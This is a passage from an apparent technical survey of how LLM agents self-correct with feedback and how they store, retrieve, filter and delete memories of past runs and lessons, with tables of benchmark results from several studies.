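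The models and methods had also changed. Chain-of-Verification, for example, has the model answer specific questions about its work, which gives it more guidance than a general request to look for problems. Tie and colleagues tested this method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard datasets and found that it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right answers wrong. By the formula above, these rates would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 84%. The true limit is probably lower, because the errors that remain at high accuracy tend to be harder to fix.

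Reflexion's results support Huang and colleagues most directly, because the same loop lowered accuracy on most datasets without tools and raised it on all those tested with tools. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck repeating wrong answers when they had no outside information. However, Reflexion without tools did not always lower accuracy. In a separate comparison on 150 MATH problems, it scored 72.8%, while the plain prompt scored 68.5%. Models trained to reason gained little from any added method, which Tie and colleagues attribute to the checking these models already do.

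### The self-correction blind spot

A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by inserting the same error either into the user's message, which the model replies to, or into the model's own answer, which the model continues. One of the simplest errors is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3.

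Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in user messages and 20% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects errors equally often in both. The measure doesn't show how good the model is at correction overall, since a model with correction rates of 4% and 1% has the same blind spot.

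Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Thinking models had small or even negative blind spots. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples written by thinking models contained dozens. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

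Adding the word "Wait" after the error, as if the model had written the word itself, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. For Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, the share of correct final answers rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% when thinking was on. The model could evidently correct most of these errors, but without "Wait" it tended to finish its answer instead. Every test case contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

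The average of 64.5% applies to planted errors, and it overstates what a change of source would achieve in practice. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Moving an error to the user's message also changes more than its apparent author, because the model then responds in a new turn instead of continuing partway through its own answer.

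### Changing who seems to have written the error

Agent software labels each message in the context with a role, such as user, model or tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label matters. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and kept the tasks where the model continued without objecting. They then asked it to check its reasoning and correct any wrong intermediate result. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a block of text marked as memory.

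The main measure was how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Repeating the claim under another role raised this by 23 to 93 percentage points in the ten of twelve combinations of model and task where the effect was statistically significant. For two of the models, the researchers also checked whether the final answer was right:

| Where the wrong claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama 3.3 70B: flagged | Llama 3.3 70B: right answer |
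|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

No change in final accuracy was statistically significant, but with 30 tasks per condition, the test could only have detected large changes. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Llama flagged the claim most often when it appeared as memory, yet gave its fewest right answers in that condition. Relabeling therefore makes errors visible, which is useful when a person or another program reads the output, but Chen and colleagues did not show that it makes the agent more accurate.

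Repetition alone explains little of the effect. When the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, flagging rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%. The wording of the label also mattered. Labeling the block with a nonsense word instead of "memory" led to flagging in only 30% of cases. The method requires someone to know which claim to repeat, so it doesn't solve how to locate an error.

Labeling a claim as a memory did not make models trust it by default. On mathematics tasks that Qwen had originally solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim planted in its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. Developers who want an agent to check its memories should therefore avoid such instructions.

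### Measuring attempts with feedback

Many tests of language models allow several attempts but keep them independent. Their usual score, Pass@K, is the share of tasks for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, propose a counterpart for attempts with feedback. The two scores differ only in what the model sees at attempt t:

Pass@K: Yₜ ~ π(· | x)

Seq@K: Yₜ ~ π(· | x, Hₜ₋₁)

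Here x is the task, Y is an attempt generated by the model π, and H contains all earlier attempts and the feedback on each. Under both scores, a task counts as solved if any of the K attempts passes. Pass@K is a necessary comparison because retries help even without memory. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

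Yen and colleagues used three main kinds of feedback. Pass/fail feedback reveals only that the attempt failed. Raw feedback from the evaluator adds details, such as failed tests or the requirements the answer didn't meet. The third kind is a critique written by a language model with or without access to the rubric, the list of grading requirements.

#### Three attempts at one task

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The hidden tests expect 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, and `None` for an empty list, a requirement the user didn't mention. The first attempt returns the middle number without sorting the list, and fails all three tests. As in Yen and colleagues' coding experiments, detailed feedback shows at most two failed tests at a time, with the expected and actual results.

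| Attempt | With pass/fail feedback | With detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns the middle item of the unsorted list. Feedback: failed. | Returns the middle item of the unsorted list. Feedback: expected 2, got 1; expected 2.5, got 3. |
| 2 | The model rereads its code and sorts the list. Feedback: failed. | The model sorts the list and averages the two middle numbers when the length is even. Feedback: an empty list should give `None` but caused an error. |
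| 3 | The model adds the averaging and guesses that an empty list should give 0. Feedback: failed. | The model returns `None` for an empty list. All tests pass. |

With pass/fail feedback, the model found two real mistakes because it could reread its code and knew the code was wrong. It could not learn from rereading what the tests expected for an empty list, because neither the task nor the code contained that information.

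#### Separating memory from added information

The study's best-known result comes from CLBench DKR, a test of reasoning with specialist knowledge in which an answer must meet every requirement of a rubric. In five independent attempts, no model solved more than about 14% of the 28 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7%. With feedback, Opus solved 50%. It wrote its own critiques but could see the rubric while writing them, so this was not unaided self-correction.

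To determine whether memory or the rubric caused the improvement, Yen and colleagues measured how many of the first attempt's unmet requirements were met in the best later attempt. The figures combine results from five models on 30 tasks each.

| What the model saw before trying again | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 36.5% |
| Earlier attempts and a failure verdict | 34.4% |
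| Earlier attempts and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Earlier attempts and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% |

When the model had a memory of its earlier attempts and was told that they had failed, it did no better than when it started again (95% confidence interval for the difference, 11.5 points worse to 5.8 points better). Critiques without the rubric didn't help either. The improvement on this test therefore came almost entirely from the information in the rubric, though the model needed some memory to use it.

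The result was different for coding, at least for the strongest model. The table shows the share of tasks solved within five attempts on MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, where the model writes a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it.

| Test and model | Independent | Pass/fail feedback | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
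| MBPP Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| MBPP Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| MBPP Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| HumanEval Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| HumanEval Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Seeing earlier attempts and knowing that they failed adds about 8 percentage points on average across the eight rows (the second column of figures minus the first), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for most of that gain. Details of the failed tests add about 27 points more. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed, which is possible in programming because the model can trace what the code does. On DKR, it would have to guess the grader's criteria.

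The details in the feedback come from the same tests that decide whether the code passes, so some of the gain behind the highest scores may not carry over to new inputs, even though the prompt told models not to write code for the specific cases shown. The scores are realistic for an agent whose user can say exactly what is wrong. In labeling tasks too, feedback with the correct labels gave models information beyond a record of their past answers.

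Models that benefit from repeated independent attempts aren't necessarily good at using feedback. Across 26 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the gain from four extra independent attempts had almost no correlation with the gain from four extra attempts with feedback (rank correlation −0.08). Yen and colleagues simulated a developer choosing among four models by testing them on ten HumanEval Pro tasks. Choosing by Pass@5 (success within five independent attempts) gave a model that solved 70.8% of other tasks with detailed feedback. Choosing by Seq@3 (success within three attempts with feedback) gave one that solved 96.8%, for about four-fifths of the testing cost.

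### How revisions fail

A model can have clear feedback in its context and still not act on it. In the coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the instructions mistakenly left out the name of the function that the tests would call, but the feedback showed it. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen resubmitted the same code twice, then remarked on the mismatch in its fourth attempt but kept the old name. Software can detect exact copies with little computation and stop the loop or change the prompt.

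Other revisions change the wrong part of the answer. GPT-5.2 was instructed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. A user asked it whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After receiving feedback that it should have declined, the model still answered the question in each new attempt and changed only the side job it recommended.

Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions by how much of the feedback they addressed. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. A second model assigned the same category in 80% of the cases it checked.

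Even a revision that addresses all the feedback can fail by breaking something that was right. In one DKR task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast against 18 requirements. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and then one of them. The fourth attempt's only failure was not flagging a damaging generalization about a group. The fifth attempt fixed that but proposed new wording for material that the rules said to escalate. The third and fourth attempts had met that requirement. This kind of failure was common on tests with many requirements and less common in coding. An agent's software should therefore check every requirement again after each revision and keep the best attempt so far in case the latest is worse.

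Preserving what was right also depends on how the software stores the earlier attempts. Yen and colleagues compared runs that kept them in full with runs that replaced them with a summary. Summarizing lowered success by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by 7.2 on a test of research reports and by 6.1 on DKR. It changed success by less than two points on the two coding tests and on AdvancedIF, a test of following instructions. One possible reason for the larger drops is that a long answer meets many requirements through particular phrases, and a summary drops those phrases, so the model has to meet all the requirements again.

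A Reflexion-style reflection is also a kind of summary, but adding one to the most recent attempt improved accuracy in Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA comparison. The two results are compatible if a written account of a failure works best alongside the attempt it describes. An agent can keep both if its context has room.

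## Storing, retrieving and deleting past runs

Feedback on earlier attempts helps an agent retry the same task. An agent with long-term memory can also use a past run for a new but similar task. If the calendar agent worked out last month how to schedule a call across time zones, the software can show it that run as an example when a similar request arrives. The designer has to decide which runs the software stores, how it finds a suitable one, and which it later deletes.

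### Finding a similar run

Most systems search their stored runs by meaning. When a run ends, the software passes the task description to an embedding model, which turns text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It saves the vector with a record of what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the software computes its vector too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

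cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths then gives a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the new task were (4, 3). A stored task at (8, 6) would have a similarity of 1, one at (3, 4) would have 0.96, and one at (0, 5) would have 0.6. The software then puts the few runs whose tasks are most similar into the context as worked examples.

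Similar tasks don't always need similar actions. "Book the London call for 3pm their time" and "Book the London call for 3pm our time" would have nearly identical vectors, but for a user in New York, copying one booking for the other request would put the call five hours off. The latest message can also be a poor search query. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. The software can have the model rewrite the query before searching, or add the agent's current subgoal to it.

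The form of the stored record also affects the search. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) used 99 bug-fixing tasks, each with one related run in a store of 300. The full transcripts were 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of dead ends. When agents searched these transcripts themselves, they picked the related run for 22.2% of the tasks. A model then reduced each run to a record of about 300 tokens describing the bug's location and cause, the fix, and how the agent checked the fix. With these short records, cosine similarity alone ranked the related run first for 62.6% of tasks. Letting a model choose among the five closest records raised this to 68.7%.

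### Recency, importance and relevance

In Generative Agents, an influential early design that Park and colleagues published in 2023, 25 characters in a simulated town stored their observations as text. According to Du, the software ranked memories by a weighted average of recency, relevance and importance. Recency decayed exponentially with time, relevance was the similarity between embeddings, and importance was a whole number that the model assigned.

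Suppose a calendar agent has to book a call with the London office. Suppose also that recency falls by 10% a day, the model rates importance out of ten, and the three quantities have equal weight.

| Stored record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked a London call 20 days ago | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| User corrected a London time 10 days ago | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
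| Booked a dentist yesterday | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Similarity alone would put the old London booking first. The combined score favors the user's correction, which is probably more useful, but it also ranks the dentist entry above the London booking. A designer could fix that by giving relevance more weight. No choice of weights would show whether the old booking was correct, because none of the three quantities depends on its correctness.

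### Which runs to store

A store that can't tell right runs from wrong ones when it searches has to rely on what the software let in. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

- The health-records agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about a hospital database. It had 2,392 tasks and saw the four most similar past runs each time.
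- The driving agent predicted a car's path in 2,000 situations, with one past run as an example. A prediction succeeded if its average distance from the true path was below a set limit.
- The network agent examined 1,200 samples of traffic between connected devices and named the type of attack, choosing from 34 categories. It saw three past runs.

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding runs to an agent's memory. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through its tasks in order. The first policy kept the starting memory fixed, and the second added every run. The third added only the runs that a language model accepted, and the fourth added only those that matched the correct answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

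| Storage policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Model as evaluator | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Correct answer as evaluator | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Storing every run did worse than adding none for all three agents, though the difference was negligible on network attacks. When the agents stored everything, their accuracy stayed flat or declined as the store grew. When the evaluator used the correct answer, accuracy kept improving over the run. The averages in the table include the early tasks, so they understate the final gap between the policies.

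The model evaluator more than doubled accuracy on health records compared with storing everything, but on driving it did worse than the fixed memory. The fixed driving memory contained true paths from the training data, and the evaluator diluted these with the agent's own predictions. Its instructions were to accept a path that generally moved toward the goal, stayed on the road and hit nothing, which is a much looser standard than being close to the true path.

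### Copying from similar runs

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the retrieved output. They measured the similarity between outputs with a method suited to each agent, such as a plagiarism detector for the health-records agent's code. As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches, and their outputs moved closer to the stored ones.

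This correlation doesn't establish that the agent copies from its memory. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so outputs would match to some extent even if the agent ignored its memory. Xiong and colleagues also plotted running averages over the sequence of tasks, and two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

Their comparison with an error-free memory is stronger evidence. For each driving task, they retrieved the same past situations but replaced the agent's stored predictions with the true paths, so any difference in performance had to come from errors in the records. The agent did better with the true paths from the start. Under the store-everything and model-evaluator policies, the gap widened as the run went on, as expected if the agent was copying errors from memory and storing the results. With the strict evaluator, the gap closed,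 and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored predictions than with the true paths. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in the fixed memory, and performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

Copying is more directly visible in robots, because their actions are coordinates. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent that failed in 93 of 510 test episodes. In 41 of those failures, at least a quarter of the positions it moved to were within a centimeter of a position in its memory. In the nut-tightening task, however, all 14 successes and all six failures reused stored positions, so reuse alone doesn't show that memory caused a failure.

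Following earlier runs can also make an agent more consistent without improving its results. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) examines agents that build machine-learning systems by searching a tree of possible solutions. The paper reports that memory made these agents follow procedures more reliably but also narrowed their search, sometimes so early that they settled on a worse solution.

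### How much an evaluator can filter out

Suppose an agent gets 60 of every 100 tasks right, and an evaluator accepts 95% of the right runs and 30% of the wrong ones. The store then gains 57 right runs and 12 wrong ones. Wrong runs make up 12 of 69 records, or about 17%, compared with 40% if the software stores everything. In general, if a is the agent's accuracy, r the share of right runs the evaluator accepts and w the share of wrong runs it accepts, the wrong share of the new records is

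(1 − a)w / (ar + (1 − a)w)

| Right runs per 100 | Evaluator accepts | Right runs stored | Wrong runs stored | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Everything | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 60 | 95% of right, 30% of wrong | 57 | 12 | 17% |
| 60 | 95% of right, 15% of wrong | 57 | 6 | 10% |
| 60 | 50% of right, 5% of wrong | 30 | 2 | 6% |
| 20 | 95% of right, 30% of wrong | 19 | 24 | 56% |

The fourth evaluator rejects half of the correct runs but still produces the memory with the smallest share of wrong runs. Rejecting a correct run loses only one example, which the agent can usually do without after thousands of tasks. The last row shows why filtering is hardest for the agents that most need it. The evaluator is the same as in the second row, but the weaker agent produces so many wrong runs that most of the accepted runs are wrong.

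If the software retrieves four records, even a 17% chance of error in each, independent of the others, means a 53% chance that at least one is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's mistakes fall at random among the wrong runs. Suppose instead that the agent and the evaluator are the same model and share a misunderstanding about time zones. Of the 40 wrong runs, the evaluator accepts the 12 that involve this misunderstanding and rejects the other 28. The store again contains 12 wrong runs out of 69, but they all concern time zones. If the agent got only three other time-zone tasks right, about 80% of the stored runs on that subject are wrong. A similarity search will retrieve those runs whenever a new time-zone task arrives, so the agent will consistently fail on such tasks even though the store's overall error rate looks acceptable.

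The model evaluator for the health-records agent relied on the agent's own report rather than a separate reviewer. It stored a run if the agent had written a word meaning that the task was finished, so it could not catch an answer that was complete but wrong. It accepted about 1,780 runs, while the agent got only about 750 tasks right in total, so more than half of the runs it added must have been wrong. Accuracy still rose well above the 13.04% from storing everything, where nearly nine in ten of the added runs were wrong. Excluding unfinished runs therefore seems to have helped a great deal.

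### Deleting records

A store can't grow forever, and deletion gives the software a second chance to remove bad records. Xiong and colleagues tested two rules. The first considers how often the software has used a record. It deletes the record if

(retrievals up to now) − (retrievals up to the start of the period) ≤ α

For the health-records agent, the period was 200 tasks and α was zero, so the software deleted any record it had not retrieved during that time. For the other two agents, the period was 300 tasks, and the software deleted any record it had retrieved fewer than two times.

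The second rule considers how the agent performed when it had the record as an example. Once the software has retrieved a record a minimum number of times, in these experiments about five, it deletes the record if

(total score of the tasks that used it) / (number of those tasks) ≤ β

The scores came from the same evaluator that decided what to store. For the driving agent, where the score was a distance, the software deleted records whose average was too high. A third version combined the two rules. Xiong and colleagues write the combination as a product, which would delete only records that fail both tests. But it left fewer records than either rule alone, so the software must have deleted records that failed either test.

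| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no deletion | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Model, by frequency | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Model, by usefulness | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Model, combined | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |
| Correct answer, no deletion | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
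| Correct answer, by frequency | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Correct answer, by usefulness | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Correct answer, combined | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |

Deleting records by frequency removed 60 to 85% of them and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 percentage points, so most stored runs were evidently redundant. The error-free comparison supports this, since the driving agent did about equally well with true paths whether the store contained every run or only those the model evaluator had accepted.

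Deleting records by usefulness raised accuracy for all three agents when the evaluator had the correct answers. This is partly because a correct run can still be a bad example. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records matched new tasks about as closely as the surviving ones did, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted records much less. For example, a calendar agent might have correctly booked a meeting on a Sunday because of a one-day conference, but that booking would be a bad example for ordinary requests.

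With the model evaluator, the same rule cut network accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. The final memory sizes suggest that this happened because the evaluator missed the agent's mistakes. It accepted at least 1,015 new runs, compared with 983 when nothing was deleted, even though the agent was right less often. An evaluator like this keeps records that lead to plausible mistakes and can delete good ones. The software uses the evaluator's judgment both to admit a record and to decide later whether it was useful, so the second check doesn't correct the first.

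The rule is also noisy when a record has few uses. The network agent was right about 60% of the time, so a record that had no effect on its performance would still have a 32% chance of seeing two or fewer successes in its first five uses. The rule would then delete it. Losing such a record does little harm in a large store, but it matters more if the record is the only one on a rare subject. A designer can reduce the risk by requiring more uses before deleting a record.

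Other systems delete records by age. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a formula that lowers a record's weight as time passes since its last successful retrieval:

w = exp(−(Δ/η)^κ)

Here Δ is the time elapsed, η sets how fast records fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a record keeps 72% of its weight after 10 days and 14% after 60. With κ at 2, it keeps 89% after 10 days and 2% after 60, so records hold most of their weight for longer and then lose it more abruptly. When the weight falls below a threshold, the software deletes or archives the record. A record's age can suggest that a fact is out of date, but it is weak evidence that a past run was wrong.

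### Stronger models and labeled failures

GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by 2026 standards, but Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found similar trends. Experiments with newer models and different kinds of records have been more favorable to storing everything.

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ran GPT-5-mini on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Over two sequences of 100 tasks each, the model completed an average of 86 tasks per sequence without memory and 97.5 with a store of all its past runs. Keeping only the latest 50 runs gave an average of 96, too close to 97.5 to distinguish the two methods. Reddy then added three artificial failed runs after each real one, all with the same task description, making up 75% of the store. With every run kept, the model still completed 95 of 100 tasks, compared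 with 88 without memory.

The search itself did get worse. Reddy counted a retrieved run as relevant if it had succeeded on a closely related task. With the unlimited store, the relevant share of the five retrieved runs fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, because the artificial failures had the same task descriptions as the real runs and so matched new tasks just as well. When the store kept only the latest 50 runs, the share fell more, from 15.8% to 3.8%, because that rule discards good and bad runs alike. With a rule that scored runs on success, redundancy and past usefulness, the share stayed near 17% and the agent had 97 successes. Reddy designed the artificial failures to test such a rule, so they favor it. The share of relevant runs is also an imperfect guide to success. On 50 new tasks, the unlimited store had the highest share and the fewest successes of any memory, though it was behind by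 only one or two tasks.

Wrong runs did less harm here, probably for two reasons. GPT-5-mini rarely failed, so the store contained few real failures. The stored records also included each run's outcome, which would make the model less likely to imitate a failed run. Xiong and colleagues' records showed only the task and what the agent did.

A test that started from weaker results favors the second explanation. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) mainly studies errors that return through rules inferred from past runs, but it also tests a store of raw runs with their outcomes. Agents with this store did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 4.7 to 23.3 percentage points. Without memory, Llama 4 Scout succeeded on only 9.4% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. Its store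 therefore probably contained mostly failures, yet using it raised the success rate to 20%.

Failed runs can be worth retrieving. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares agents that stored only successes, only failures or both. On a task that required ten pieces of evidence, an agent without memory made a single generic search and selected tools that covered 20% of what it needed. With only failed runs in memory, the agent split the request into five searches and covered 80% in ten turns. With only successful runs, it reached the same coverage in five turns. With both, it also took five turns and made no failed tool calls. None of the agents got the final answer entirely right. The paper recommends storing only successes when cost matters most and storing both when coverage matters most.

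These results suggest that labeling failed runs is better than discarding them, provided the labels are correct. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports that marking records changed outcomes only when the marks correlated with the truth. A poor evaluator that would fail to filter out wrong runs will also label them as successes.

A strong model can lose accuracy even when every stored run is right. Chen and colleagues gave five Claude models a short record of a past bug fix, either the one their search had retrieved or the one that the benchmark identified as related. The store contained only solved runs. These are the shares of the 99 bugs that each model fixed, in one attempt per condition:

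| Model | No memory | Retrieved record | Related record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 42.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

With memory, the three weaker models fixed slightly more bugs and the two stronger ones fixed fewer. Bad retrieval can't explain the losses, because their scores also fell when the benchmark chose the record. Chen and colleagues suggest that the record displaced reasoning that would have found the bug unaided. Most of the differences are small, though, and a change of a few bugs could be chance, since Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs in three repetitions without memory. The eight-bug loss for Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single comparison.

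For Sonnet 4.5, the form of the record mattered more than whether it came from a related run. The full transcript of the related run left accuracy unchanged and raised the cost of each task by about 70%. The agent mentioned only 27% of the file and function names in the transcript, compared with 69% of those in the short record. The complete system also showed the agent the old code changes, one time only, if its own fix failed a test. Over three repetitions, this system resolved 27.6% of bugs, compared with 24.9% without memory. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system cost 17% less to run because the agent needed to explore less.

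### Learning which records are useful

Instead of deleting records that lead to failure, the software can learn to retrieve them less often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each record a value Q that estimates how useful it is. After a task, the software updates the value of every record it retrieved:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the result of the task, and α sets how far one result moves the estimate. If two records start at 0.5 and α is 0.2, three successes raise one to 0.74 and three failures lower the other to 0.26. For a new task, the software first selects records by cosine similarity. It then ranks them by

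(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

after putting both quantities on a common scale. The weight λ determines how much past usefulness counts. Two records with nearly the same description, such as the two London bookings, can then end up with different ranks if one of them keeps leading to mistakes. Over four sets of tasks, the method solved an average of 3.8% more tasks at least once than the best alternative memory. With the memory frozen, it did 2.8% better on new tasks.

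Software can also learn when to search. The controller in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among actions such as retrieving a few records, retrieving many, searching again with a different query, deleting or doing nothing. It keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each kind of situation, such as when the agent is repeating itself. It needs no extra model calls. With GPT-4.1-mini on ALFWorld, adding the controller to an existing memory system raised success from 59.7% to 64.9%. Adding features that reuse plans and split up tasks raised it to 67.9%. On GAIA, the test of general assistant work, the gain was 1.2 points, or about two tasks. Most of these comparisons used a single run.

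Other researchers train the model itself to manage the store. According to *Memory Type Varies* (2026), a common method lets the model add, update or delete a record, or leave the store alone, and rewards it for correct answers to later questions. The paper reports that such models consistently beat fixed rules on tests about long conversations. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a model to manage its context and its long-term store together. Du reports that the model learned to discard near-duplicate records that added nothing new.

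All of these methods still depend on an evaluator, because each one learns from a reward. In training, the reward usually comes from an answer key or a simulated environment that detects success. In ordinary use, the only reward available may be a model's rating of the agent's answers, and a policy that learns from those ratings will favor the records that lead to answers the model rates highly.

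Deletion is especially hard to learn because its benefits arrive late. Jiang and colleagues point out that their controller gives each action credit only for the current task, although removing a bad record mostly helps later tasks. The harm from a wrong deletion can arrive late too. Du warns that a learned policy could delete safety-critical information, such as a rarely needed warning about a production database. Archiving records instead of erasing them at least lets a developer restore the warning.

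## Storing lessons drawn from past runs

A stored run shows what an agent did on one task, so the model has to work out which parts apply to each new task. Many systems instead have a model do this once and save the result as a lesson, such as a rule, strategy or procedure. A lesson takes up much less context than a run and can apply to tasks that look quite different from the original. But a model can draw a wrong lesson even from runs that were all correct.

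Suppose the calendar agent has booked five planning sessions, all in the morning because the user's afternoons were full. A model that reads these runs might infer "Book planning sessions in the morning" or "Check the calendar and choose a free hour". Both rules fit all five runs, but only the second will still work when the user's mornings fill up. To choose between them, the model has to judge which details mattered and when the pattern holds. If the agent later sees only the morning rule, it has no record that the afternoons were full.

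### Early insights and current skills

*ExpeL* (2023) describes an early system that carried lessons from one task to another, whereas Reflexion kept its reflections for retries of the same task. A model compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, then looks for patterns across successful runs of different tasks. It edits an existing list of insights instead of starting over, partly because even a successful run can be inefficient and suggest a bad rule. On a new task, the agent can use the insights and the most similar successful runs.

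Many agents now load lessons as skills, which are packages of written instructions for a kind of task. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found that agents scored 6.06 points higher with skills than with a memory of past workflows in matched comparisons. In 65.7% of the cases they classified, the skill worked by giving the agent a steady procedure, and in only 4.5% by supplying a missing fact. Skills failed when they rested on brittle assumptions or didn't fit the new context.

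### ReasoningBank

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a long-term memory out of lessons alone. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. For every task in a sequence, the system works as follows:

1. The software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the model's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A model reads the run and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
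4. A model writes several new lessons. Successful runs yield strategies, and failed runs yield warnings.
5. The software adds the new lessons to the store.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They compared it with Synapse, which retrieves past runs, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures taken from successful runs. These are the shares of tasks completed:

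| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
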